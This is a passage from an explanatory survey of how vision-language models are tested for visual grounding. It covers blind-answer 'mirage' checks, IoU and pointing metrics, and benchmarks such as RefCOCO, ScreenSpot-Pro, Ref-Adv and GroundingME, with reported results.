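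Even that conclusion requires an allowance for luck. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected from chance before taking the ratio:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

For the invented model with 80% and 60%, the result is 64% if each question has four options, but 33% if they are yes/no questions. On real benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had almost the same uncorrected ratio on BLINK (83%) as on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse (85%), but the corrected ratios were 27% and 66%.

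Ye and colleagues also showed that a model can use images it never learned from. They trained copies of the same model on geometry problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. One copy saw the diagrams, and another saw a grey rectangle in place of each one. On new problems with real diagrams, the first gained 24 points and the second 12.5. When tested without the diagrams, neither gained more than 4 points, so most of the second copy's improvement depended on seeing them.

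Pairs of images test more directly whether a model uses the image. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) pairs images that require opposite answers to the same question. A model that ignores the images and gives the same answer to both scores 50% but never gets a whole pair right. Ye and colleagues likewise moved one point in a chart and kept the question the same. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary open-ended questions but got none of these pairs right.

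Some recent benchmarks are hard to answer by guessing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask open-ended questions about things people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a blind gap of 47 points and a mirage score of 12%. Without them, it solved only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. Its blind successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports average blind gaps of 16 to 45 points for six open models.

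A large gap between scores with and without the image shows that a model used the image, but not that it used the relevant details. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven open models on benchmarks that include POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph. All seven models' scores fell to about chance without the image. But deleting three quarters of the visual tokens at random lowered two models' POPE scores by only about 3%, and the scores of two larger models did not decline steadily as more tokens were deleted.

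One reason is that the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens still carry some of what the deleted ones showed. But Lan and colleagues found similar results when they altered the photographs themselves. When they blacked out the object along its outline, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that it was present in 90% of cases, down from 96%. Covering the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its shape, lowered this to 74%. When an image generator replaced the object with a different one, six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. The rest of the scene often makes an object likely, as a baseball field does for a glove. A yes/no score also misses partial effects, because the models' preference for "yes" weakened even when the answer stayed the same.

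When they could answer "unknown", Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-32B did so for about 80% of heavily distorted images, but never when the image was missing.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the correct answers. They prove that the lowest loss a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with the image by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If the questions mostly determine the answers, ignoring the image barely raises the loss. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

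Their experiments fit this account. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary questions with the correct images raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 96%. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, brought the rate down to 6%, but the model then failed to answer 22% of questions with a valid image, compared with 2% before.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect in medicine. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained to answer questions about medical images. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, but image sensitivity (the share of answers that changed when another image from the same benchmark replaced the correct one) fell from 48.2% to 39.8%.

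The evidence is only suggestive. The gain in accuracy amounts to about nine questions out of 400, and the blind gap fell only from 13.0 to 12.5 points. Also, an unchanged answer is not always a mistake. If both scans show a normal liver, "normal" is correct for both.

Ye and colleagues found a clearer version of the pattern with paired images. In two long training runs on geometry problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while its success at locating and reading named points in charts fell from 45.5% to about 41%. This decline is not inevitable, since training with real images slightly improved the same skill in a 7-billion-parameter model. When they trained the larger model on questions it could hardly ever answer without the image, its accuracy at finding the right point in crowded charts rose from 42.5% to 87.5%.

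### Visual details in explanations

Zafar and colleagues also measured a hallucinated visual reasoning rate, which is the share of responses that add a visual claim not found in the question and give the same answer when the image is swapped. The rate was between 38% and 43% for the three versions they tested. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes one case in which a version trained only on text received a chest X-ray and the question "Is the liver normal?" Its response said that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for judging the liver, but still described a normal liver. The rate probably overstates how often models mention visual details that don't affect their answers, since it also counts answers that are correct for both images.

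Blind runs provide firmer evidence about explanations because the model has no image to take details from. Models can still write convincing visual reasoning in these runs. A remark about a notch in the rim is therefore no evidence that a model looked at the mug, though a reader can still check whether the notch exists. Such explanations also make automated judges accept more wrong answers.

It is harder to establish whether the same thing happens when the image is present. In *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for signs of it inside two open models. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and genuine if the model replied that it couldn't answer without the image. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations while the image was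 present. In the main test, which used reworded versions of the same questions to limit verbal clues, the probes were right 57% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that models produce mirages in two ways, either by answering from clues in the text or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answering from that. They base this partly on how much a question's text raises the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?" For one of the models, the text raised this probability on MMMU-Pro but not on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. If this account is right, removing clues from the text would prevent only the mirages that come from those clues.

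They present the distinction as a hypothesis. Their labels have the same weakness as every comparison of answers given with and without an image, because a model that gives the same answer both times may still have used the image to confirm what it would have guessed.

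## How grounding tests are built and scored

A model may be able to guess from a question that a mug is blue, but it can rarely guess where in the photograph the mug is. A test that requires a location is therefore harder to pass without the image. How much a good score means depends on what the tester gives the model, what kind of mark the model must make, and how close that mark must be to the target.

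### One test item, step by step

Each item in a grounding test has an image, a phrase, and a target, which is the region a person has marked as correct. For a photograph of a kitchen, the phrase might be "the mug with the chipped rim" and the target a box around that mug. Coordinates give the distance in pixels right and down from the image's top left corner, so a box from (100, 100) to (200, 200) is a square 100 pixels wide.

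The model receives the photograph and the phrase and returns a box from (120, 120) to (220, 220). It has picked the right mug, but its box is 20 pixels too far to the right and 20 pixels too low. The usual measure of how well two boxes agree is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = shared area ÷ total area covered

The shared area runs from (120, 120) to (200, 200), which is 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels. Each box covers 10,000 pixels. Adding their areas counts the shared area twice, so the two boxes together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600 pixels.

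IoU = 6,400 ÷ 13,600 ≈ 0.47

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. Most tests set a threshold, usually 0.5, and report accuracy as the share of items on which the model's box reaches it. The box around the blue mug fails. If it had been off by 18 pixels in each direction instead of 20, its IoU would have been 0.51 and it would have passed. A box around the red mug has an IoU of 0 and fails too, so accuracy doesn't distinguish a slightly misplaced box from the wrong choice of object. The average IoU over all items preserves some of that difference.

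A pointing test accepts any point inside the target. The centre of the model's box is at (170, 170), which is inside the true box, so the same output would pass. The two rules differ more for small objects. If the mug were only 50 pixels wide, a box of the right size with the same 20-pixel error would have an IoU of 0.22, but its centre would still be inside the target. Pointing is sometimes the less sensible rule. A box around the whole photograph has a tiny IoU with a mug in the middle, yet its centre would count as a correct point.

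### Referring expressions

The best-known grounding tests grew out of a two-player game. One player saw a photograph with one object marked and wrote a phrase describing it. The other saw the photograph and the phrase, and clicked on the object the phrase seemed to describe. If the click was correct, both scored points and swapped roles. This gave players a reason to write phrases that another person could follow.

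The survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020) points out that some photographs in ReferItGame, the first large collection, contained only one object of a given kind. "The mug" is enough to identify the only mug in a kitchen, and a model that can recognise a mug will find it. RefCOCO, described in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* (2016), used the same game with photographs that had at least two objects of the same kind, and 3.9 on average. The players wrote 142,209 expressions for 50,000 objects, averaging 3.6 words each.

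Many of these expressions, such as "giraffe on left", relied on position. A second collection, RefCOCO+, banned location words, so players wrote phrases like "giraffe with lowered head". For a third, RefCOCOg, workers wrote descriptions outside the game, without a partner, and averaged 8.4 words per description. The three collections therefore place different demands on a model, although papers often report results on them side by side.

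Wang and Rambow (2026) write in *When Seeing Is Not Enough* that recent models have largely saturated the standard benchmarks of this kind. Models may also have seen RefCOCO's test photographs in training, which makes a high score weaker evidence of grounding. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection that developers often use for training, and Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation* that RefCOCO's test photographs overlap with COCO's training set. Newer tests, such as Ref-Adv and those that include phrases with no valid target, are meant to be harder.

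### Every phrase in a caption

A referring expression picks out one thing, but a sentence in a description usually mentions several. In *Flickr30k Entities*, Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) had workers link the noun phrases in 158,915 captions to boxes in 31,783 photographs. The workers also linked different phrases for the same thing, so "a man" in one caption and "a musician" in another could share a box. Words for events and whole scenes, such as "parade", have no box.

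The model receives a photograph, a caption and a list of the caption's noun phrases, and has to return a box for each phrase that has an annotated box. A returned box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box is at least 0.5. For the caption "a red mug on the shelf and a blue mug on the table", the model would have to find four boxes. A model that swapped the two mugs would get two of the boxes wrong, even though the caption is accurate.

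The best method in the 2016 comparison by Plummer and colleagues placed 50.9% of the phrases correctly. Always choosing the largest candidate region achieved 24%, because people tend to write about large things. Locations are harder to guess than colours, but a grounding score still needs to be compared with that of a simple guess.

Accuracy also varied by type of phrase, from 69% for vehicles to 17% for body parts. This was partly because the system chose from 200 candidate boxes it had proposed for each photograph. Only about half of the annotated body parts had a good enough candidate, so even perfect choices would have failed on the other half.

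### Points instead of boxes

*PointArena* (2025) introduced Point-Bench, a set of 982 images with instructions that a model answers by pointing. The targets are masks, so a point in the gap inside a mug's handle could miss even though a box around the mug would contain it. When an instruction has several targets, the model must place one point on each target and no others. If there are three blue cars, the model fails if it marks only two of them, or if it marks all three and also a red van.

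The five categories test different skills. In the "steerable" category, the image contains a marked point, and the instruction refers to that point without naming the object. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Clark and colleagues reported in March 2026 for people, their own MolmoPoint-8B and Google's Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5.

| Category | Example of a target | People | MolmoPoint-8B | Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5 |
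|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The leftmost tree | 83.6 | 76.9 | 69.7 |
| Affordance | The handle used for pouring | 92.3 | 85.9 | 69.7 |
| Counting | All the blue cars | 95.6 | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| Steerable | The item closest to the marked point | 86.3 | 39.0 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | The tallest man-made object | 87.8 | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Average | | 89.1 | 70.7 | 67.1 |

MolmoPoint-8B had the highest average of any model in the comparison, but it was weak on instructions relative to a marked point. Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5 did much better on those, so not all models share the weakness. The averages are also a poor measure of how often models fail on everyday requests, because the annotators who wrote the instructions tried each one on three models and kept it only if at most one succeeded.

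Pointing accuracy seems to depend heavily on training with pointing examples. *PointArena* reports that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 17.4%, while its successor Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose training included a large collection of such examples, scored 52.3%. The two models also differ in other ways. Size made little difference within Qwen2.5-VL, where the 72-billion-parameter version scored within three points of the 7-billion-parameter one. Scores fell when models were asked to reason in words before pointing, from 46.8% to 30.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 29.5% to 26.6% for GPT-4o. A low score on Point-Bench may therefore mean that a model has had little training in giving coordinates, even if it can tell which object the instruction means.

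*PointArena* also tested whether the scores matter in practice by having a robot arm pick up and place objects where a model pointed. The arm's success closely followed the Point-Bench scores, but the comparison covered only two models and one person.

### Buttons and icons on a screen

Software agents that operate a computer need grounding to click on the right button. In *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "delete file or folder", and has to give the position of the matching element. The researchers recruited people with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. These experts took screenshots during their normal work, drew boxes around the target elements and wrote the instructions. At least two annotators then checked each of the 1,581 items to make sure that only one element fit each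 instruction.

A point is correct if it falls inside the target box. If a model returns a box, its centre counts as the point. The targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2% in the earlier ScreenSpot benchmark. On a screen of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, that is a square about 51 pixels wide, and a random click would hit it less than once in a thousand tries. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that some screenshots are as large as 5,120 by 2,880 pixels.

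The best model that Li and colleagues tested, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9% in early 2025. Low image resolution was probably a large part of the problem. One early model took images of 448 by 448 pixels, and shrinking a 2,560-pixel-wide screen to that width would leave a 51-pixel-wide button about 9 pixels wide. Accuracy rose to 48.1%, with no further training, when GPT-4o predicted where the target might be and OS-Atlas-7B then searched enlarged sections of the screen. Some of that gain may have come from what GPT-4o had learned about how programs arrange their menus.

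By March 2026, a version of MolmoPoint trained on screenshots had reached 61.1%. Later that year, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without tools. GPT-6 Astra missed less than a third as many targets as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same comparison lists 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, measured on Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

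ScreenSpot-Pro has gone from very hard to nearly solved in under two years, and current models can locate very small targets in crowded images. This skill may not transfer fully to photographs, where two mugs may differ only by a chip. About 63% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets carry a text label, so models can find many of them largely by reading, and most buttons differ in name or symbol from their neighbours.

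### Finding the phrases as well as the regions

In all of these tests, someone has already chosen the words that the model must locate. Zhang, Gao and colleagues removed this help in *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (August 2026). In their test, the model gets an image and a text, and must work out which words refer to something visible and mark the region, or mask, of each thing they refer to. If a caption mentions "a blue mug" and later says that "it" has a chipped rim, the model should match both mentions to the same mask.

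The model returns a list of pairs, each linking words to a mask, and the tester has to decide which of these to compare with which annotated pair. Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm, finds the one-to-one assignment with the greatest total agreement, so a model can't earn credit twice for the same mug. For the joint score, a pair counts as correct only if the words and the mask each overlap their annotated counterparts with an IoU above 0.5. The IoU of the words works like that of the boxes, but with characters in place of pixels. The score itself is F1, which penalises both missing pairs and superfluous ones:

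F1 = 2 × correct pairs ÷ (predicted pairs + annotated pairs)

Suppose the caption reads "The kitchen has a red mug on the shelf and a blue mug on the table", and the annotators have marked four pairs of phrase and mask, one each for the two mugs, the shelf and the table. A model returns five pairs because it adds one for "the kitchen", and it swaps the two mugs' masks. It has still found all four phrases and all four regions, so the score for phrases alone and the score for regions alone are both 2 × 4 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.89. But only the shelf and the table have both the right phrase and the right mask, so the joint score is 2 × 2 ÷ (5 + 4) = 0.44. Scores that combine an answer with a mask also require both to be right.

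The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on long captions that mention many objects. SAM 3, a segmentation model, turned the boxes from two of the systems into masks. Grounding DINO is a specialised object detector, and ConCor-1 is the model Zhang and colleagues built for the task.

| System | Phrases | Regions | Phrase and region together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO with SAM 3 | 39.8 | 64.8 | 34.1 |
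| GPT-5.4 with SAM 3 | 88.9 | 47.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5, trained for the task | 93.1 | 63.4 | 59.9 |
| ConCor-1 | 93.4 | 91.9 | 88.8 |

GPT-5.4 identified which words referred to visible things almost as well as ConCor-1, but its joint score was less than half as high. Its scores for phrases and for pairs were almost the same as those of the invented model that swapped the mugs, but for a different reason. GPT-5.4 scored only 47.4 for regions alone, so it lost most of its points by not marking the right pixels. When it marked a region correctly, it usually attached it to the right phrase.

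The pipeline may account for part of this. GPT-5.4 wrote bounding boxes and SAM 3 outlined whatever it found in them, so a slightly misplaced box could produce the outline of a neighbouring object and count as a complete failure. But SAM 3 reached 64.8 when it worked from Grounding DINO's boxes, so the conversion to masks can't explain the whole shortfall. GPT-5.4's joint score was only 37.3 even on the shorter Flickr30k captions, so long captions were not the main cause.

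ConCor-1 is built on a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Its input includes extra tokens that each stand for a possible pair. For each token, the model predicts a set of words, a mask and the likelihood that the pair is real, rather than writing coordinates. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5 in the table is the same size but writes its outlines as text, and its joint score is 29 points lower. Both were trained on captions from the same collection as the test. On a separate set of short referring expressions, where the model also has to mark other objects that the expression mentions, ConCor-1 scored 70.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 25.5. How a model gives locations therefore has a large effect on its grounding score, apart from how well it understands the words.

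### Describing an object so that a listener can find it

A tester can also reverse the task by marking the blue mug and asking the model to write a phrase for it. A listener who sees only the photograph and the phrase then has to find the mug. The model doesn't give a location, so a weakness with coordinates can't lower its score. "A ceramic mug with a handle" is true but would fail, because it also fits the red mug.

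Ma and colleagues ran this test with 1,485 images from outside the COCO collection. Two thirds of the images contained other objects of the same kind as the target. The models saw the target in a red box and had to describe it so that it could be told apart from everything else in the image. Human listeners then clicked on the object they thought was meant, or reported that no object or several objects matched the description.

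Listeners found the right object from 92.2% of people's spoken expressions and 89.3% of their written ones. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 59.8%. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score to 65.6%, while asking it to be brief lowered the score to 51.7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers don't show how well current models would do.

The failures occurred mainly where there were distractors, meaning other objects of the same kind as the target. Listeners found the target from 83.3% of GPT-4o's expressions when there were no distractors, but from only 48.1% when there were. For people's spoken expressions, the figure hardly changed (93.5% and 91.7%). The most common complaint about GPT-4o was that its expression fitted several objects. Its expressions were also wordy. In those that identified the target, about 90% of GPT-4o's words contributed nothing to finding it, compared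 with less than 10% of people's words. People often just gave the object's position, while the models listed colours, materials and other features.

By contrast, GPT-4o's expressions had a higher average CLIPScore (80.8) than people's spoken (71.6) or written (70.4) expressions. A long list of true features fits the image well whether or not it distinguishes the target, so the same expressions can get good description scores and still fail to refer. CogVLM-Grounding, a model trained to locate objects, scored highest or nearly highest on most automatic measures, but listeners found the target from only a third of its expressions.

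Replacing the human listener with a model makes the test cheaper but changes the result. When CogVLM-Grounding was the listener, it found the target from about 64% of the expressions people produced, while human listeners found it from about 90%. A poor score from an automatic listener may therefore reflect the listener's own limits.

### Reference as a conversation

In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 2001 of pairs of people doing a matching task. One person described pictures of dogs or baskets, and a partner, who could ask what an ambiguous phrase meant, picked them out from a larger set. All ten pairs matched every picture correctly. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the transcripts and the pictures, and averaged between 46% and 76% correct.

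Comparing the models with 100% is a little unfair, because they could only read the conversations. In a 1989 experiment, people who listened to such conversations without taking part matched about 80% of the pictures in the first round and about 90% by the fourth.

In August 2026, Wang and Rambow tested eight newer models and let them ask questions. A "matcher" model had to find each target among 12 to 18 numbered pictures of dogs, baskets or abstract shapes called tangrams. GPT-5.4 played the "director", who knew the target and answered from a description that a person had given in an earlier conversation. The matcher answers with a number instead of drawing a box, so its score measures only whether it can tell which picture the words refer to.

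The task had four versions. In the first, the matcher received the full description and could not ask questions. In the second, it received the full description and could ask questions. In the third, it received only one vague detail and could ask questions. In the fourth, it received nothing and had to find the target by asking questions that the director answered with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the models.

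| Matcher | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | Vague detail, questions allowed | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |

With the best version of the task for each set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.8 points behind people, GPT-5.5 was 25.3 points behind, and Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest model, was 61.4 points behind. GPT-5.5's gap was largest on the tangrams, where it trailed people by 40.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed them by 6. Tangrams have no usual names, so speakers describe the same shape in very different ways.

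Questions helped a little when the matcher already had a description. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also recovered fully when the first description was vague. But every model did worse when it had to find the target through questions alone, even though it asked the most questions in that version. The models tended to be overconfident, and they changed an earlier choice in fewer than 2% of cases. Of the 49 changes, 26 corrected a mistake.

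The human scores come from free conversation between two people, so they can't be fairly compared with model scores on the version with yes/no answers, which no person attempted. The main experiment may also understate what some models can do. GPT-5.4 normally ran without extended reasoning. When Wang and Rambow set its reasoning to high, its accuracy on tangrams rose from 52.4% to 61.3% with questions allowed, but did not improve without them.

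The models usually found more targets from GPT-5.4's descriptions than from people's. A test in which one model writes the descriptions and another finds the targets could therefore overstate how well either would do with a person.

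## Correct regions without understanding, and wrong regions despite it

A box around the right mug shows that a model understood "the mug with the chipped rim" only if the model needed the phrase to find it. If the chipped mug is also the largest thing on the table, a model could mark it without using anything after the word "mug". The opposite error occurs when a model works out which mug the phrase means but draws the box beside it. Researchers have looked for both errors by keeping the photograph the same and changing either the phrase or the form of the answer.

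### Finding the target without the whole phrase

In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the referring expressions in the three RefCOCO collections. In one check, they replaced every expression with "the one", which gives no information about the target. In another, they shuffled the words, so that "a red ball with yellow stripes" became "with yellow red ball stripes a". They also had a language model delete one descriptor at random, which might turn "the blue mug on the table" into "the mug on the table". They used the usual IoU threshold of 0.5.

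The table shows the results in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from 2025. The last row is for Ref-Adv, a benchmark that Dong and colleagues published in February 2026.

| Collection | Original phrase | "The one" | Words shuffled | One descriptor deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7 | 35.1 | 82.8 | 88.0 |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9 | 39.4 | 78.2 | 83.6 |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9 | 38.3 | 75.3 | 85.3 |
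| Ref-Adv | 58.3 | 21.4 | 41.5 | 51.9 |

On RefCOCO, the model found more than a third of the targets when given a phrase that described nothing. Some of this is luck, because many RefCOCO images contain only one distractor, so a model that guesses the right kind of object has an even chance of picking the target. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have also learned regularities from training on similar data. A score of 35% on RefCOCO is therefore no evidence that a model can use a referring expression.

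The shuffling result is harder to interpret because RefCOCO phrases are short, and a person can still understand "left giraffe on". The score of 82.8% therefore shows that RefCOCO seldom requires word order, but not whether the model would use word order when necessary. Order matters more in a phrase that relates two objects, such as "the red mug behind the blue mug", because the same words could describe the other mug. Shuffling reduced the model's correct answers by 29% on Ref-Adv, where such phrases are more common, and by 11% on RefCOCO.

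Deleting a descriptor tests whether a phrase contains more detail than the model needs. If every detail is necessary, the shortened phrase fits at least two objects, and even a perfect reader would be right only about half the time. On RefCOCO, accuracy fell by less than five points, so most of the phrases must have had an unnecessary detail or too few details to have anything useful to delete.

### Phrases with nothing to spare

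Dong and colleagues designed Ref-Adv so that a model would need the whole phrase to identify the target. Each image contains at least two other objects of the same kind as the target, and four on average. One of them is a hard distractor, which fits only part of the phrase.

When GPT-4o was asked to describe a target directly, it listed far more features than anyone would need. The task was therefore split into steps. GPT-4o first picked out the two most similar objects in the image, then listed what distinguished this pair from the other objects and what distinguished the two from each other. It then wrote a phrase using as few of these features as would identify the target. In a kitchen with two blue mugs and a red one, the result might be "the blue mug that isn't chipped". About a fifth of the phrases contain a negation of this kind. Annotators wrote some of the phrases. Three people checked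 every item, and only 18.7% of the machine-written phrases satisfied all three.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3% on Ref-Adv when it reasoned step by step before giving its box, and 54.1% when it did not. It scored 92.7% on RefCOCO, and this gap is the clearest sign that high scores on the older collections overstated what models could do. When models failed on Ref-Adv, they often chose the hard distractor.

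Ref-Adv doesn't eliminate all shortcuts. If every descriptor in its phrases were necessary, deleting one should have cut accuracy roughly in half, but accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 51.9%. Perhaps some descriptors are still redundant, or the model often wasn't using the deleted one.

Newer models do better, but not by much. On a subset of 1,142 items that Dong and colleagues released, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 52% to 54%. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, scored 67.3% with 27 billion parameters and 68.0% in its largest version, with 397 billion, so making the model almost 15 times larger gained less than one point. Reasoning helped more, as the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason at length scored 59.5% and the ordinary version 47.2%. Even the largest Qwen3.5 model found only 56.6% of targets with seven or more distractors.

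*FORUM* (Sato, Sanda and colleagues, September 2026) reported 65.1% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 64.7% for Google's Gemma-4-31B on the same subset. Combining the boxes from these two and a third model, and keeping the region that the most models agreed on, raised the score to 69.8%. Asking one model repeatedly tends to reproduce its mistake, whereas models from different developers are less likely to choose the same wrong look-alike. Errors correlated at 0.47 across model families and 0.63 within them. All of these models are open, so the best commercial models may score higher.

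### Phrases that fit nothing in the picture

A stricter check makes the phrase false. *KnowDR-REC* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, August 2025) does this with 1,042 items based on group photographs from Wikipedia. Each phrase identifies one person through a fact about the world, as "the 2022 Nobel laureate in Physics" would. The researchers then changed one element of the fact, such as the year, and checked by hand that the new phrase fitted nobody in the photograph.

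Many models put their box in the same place anyway. The table gives the percentage of boxes on the original target. For false phrases, it covers cases where the model still drew a box.

| Model | True phrase | False phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok-2 Vision | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1 | 1.0 |

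Jin and colleagues call the underlying pattern "Visual Grounding without Understanding". They had the models reason in words before drawing a box, which showed whether a model had worked out who the phrase meant. Qwen-VL-Plus worked this out for only 39.8% of the true phrases. It drew a correct box for 83.7% of those, but also for 51.9% of the phrases it had not worked out.

The researchers suspect that the models have memorised associations between pictures and people, but there are simpler explanations. The researchers found the photographs by searching for the target's name, so the target may often be the most prominent person in the group, and a model could pick out that person even if the description said only "the one". A model might also disregard a wrong year, as a helpful person might, and point to the laureate the speaker evidently had in mind. But Qwen-VL-Plus doesn't seem to have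 detected the error. When asked whether the person described was in the picture, it answered correctly 51.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same question correctly 82.0% of the time but still drew a box for 79.3% of the items that had no valid target. Its figure in the table is 1.0% because its boxes had moved away from the original person, not because it left them out. A model's ability to recognise a false phrase is separate from its tendency to leave out the box.

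*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, December 2025) also found that models rarely reject a description that matches nothing in the picture. A fifth of its 1,005 items have such a description, which annotators made by adding a small error to an accurate one. The correct response is to return no box. Sixteen of the 25 models never did this on these items, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did it on 7% of them.

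The remaining items are also hard. Most descriptions have more than 18 words, half of the targets cover less than 1% of the image, and the images usually contain several objects of the same kind. Some targets are partly hidden, and others can be identified only by counting along a row. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored highest overall with 45.1%. It got none of the absent-target items right, which capped its score at 80%, and its accuracy on items with a target was about 56%.

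A wrong box on an absent-target item doesn't always mean that the model missed the error. In an example from Li and colleagues, the description mentions a fair-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the only similar child in the photograph is wearing short sleeves and blue shorts. In one run, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B listed these differences and returned no box. In another, it listed the same differences, speculated that the description might contain a mistake, and boxed the child.

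Choosing between such runs helped a little. On average, the model answered 5.7% of absent-target items correctly. This rose to 15.9% when it generated 16 responses to each item and a second copy of the model selected the one with the best reasoning.

Training has a larger effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg phrases, some of which they had made false, and its accuracy on *GroundingME* items with no target rose from zero to as much as 27.9%. On false phrases of the kind it had trained on, it reached 97.3%. But its accuracy on *GroundingME* items with a target fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or lower. Similarly, when Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about blank images, it began to decline valid questions too.

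### Choosing a marked box or writing coordinates

The KnowDR-REC results also show the reverse problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out who the phrase meant in 89.1% of cases but drew a correct box in only 21.9%. Even when it had worked out who was meant, its box was correct only 23.5% of the time. Perhaps the model could get the name from a fact in the phrase, such as a Nobel prize, but didn't recognise the face. It may also have known which person to mark but been unable to write the right coordinates.

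One way to separate these possibilities is to let the model choose from regions already drawn. Dong and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, which is poor at giving coordinates. A segmentation model outlined and numbered the objects in each image, and GPT-4o answered with a number. With this method, GPT-4o scored 63.7% on Ref-Adv, more than any other model in the main comparison. However, the numbers also reduce the picture to a short list of candidates, which may itself have raised the score.

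Mundra, Mondal and colleagues compared the two formats on the same models in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (October 2026). Their benchmark uses crowded scenes, where the target has an average of 47.7 other objects of its kind around it. A question might be about the colour of one plant pot among dozens, which the phrase has to identify by its features and neighbours. In the localisation test, six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters either chose among four boxes drawn on the image or wrote the coordinates of a box themselves. A written box counted as correct if it overlapped more with the target than with any other annotated object, which is more lenient than requiring an IoU of 0.5.

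| Model | Choosing among four boxes (%) | Writing coordinates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.4 | 17.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 54.8 | 17.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 54.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 52.9 | 9.1 |
| Chance | 25 | about 9 |

Mundra and colleagues point out that much of this gap comes from the number of options. A typical image has about 14 annotated objects, and a model that writes coordinates could choose any of them, whereas a model that picks from marked boxes has only four options. The models did 2.1 to 2.4 times as well as guessing with the marked boxes and 0.9 to 2.8 times as well with coordinates. By that measure, Qwen3-VL-8B did better with coordinates than with marked boxes.

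Dividing by chance introduces its own bias, because a perfect score is 4 times chance with four boxes but about 11 times chance with coordinates. The number of options also can't explain the results of the last two models in the table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. A model that picks the target out of four objects more than half the time should also do better than chance among 14. These two did no better than chance, so part of their difficulty must lie in producing coordinates.

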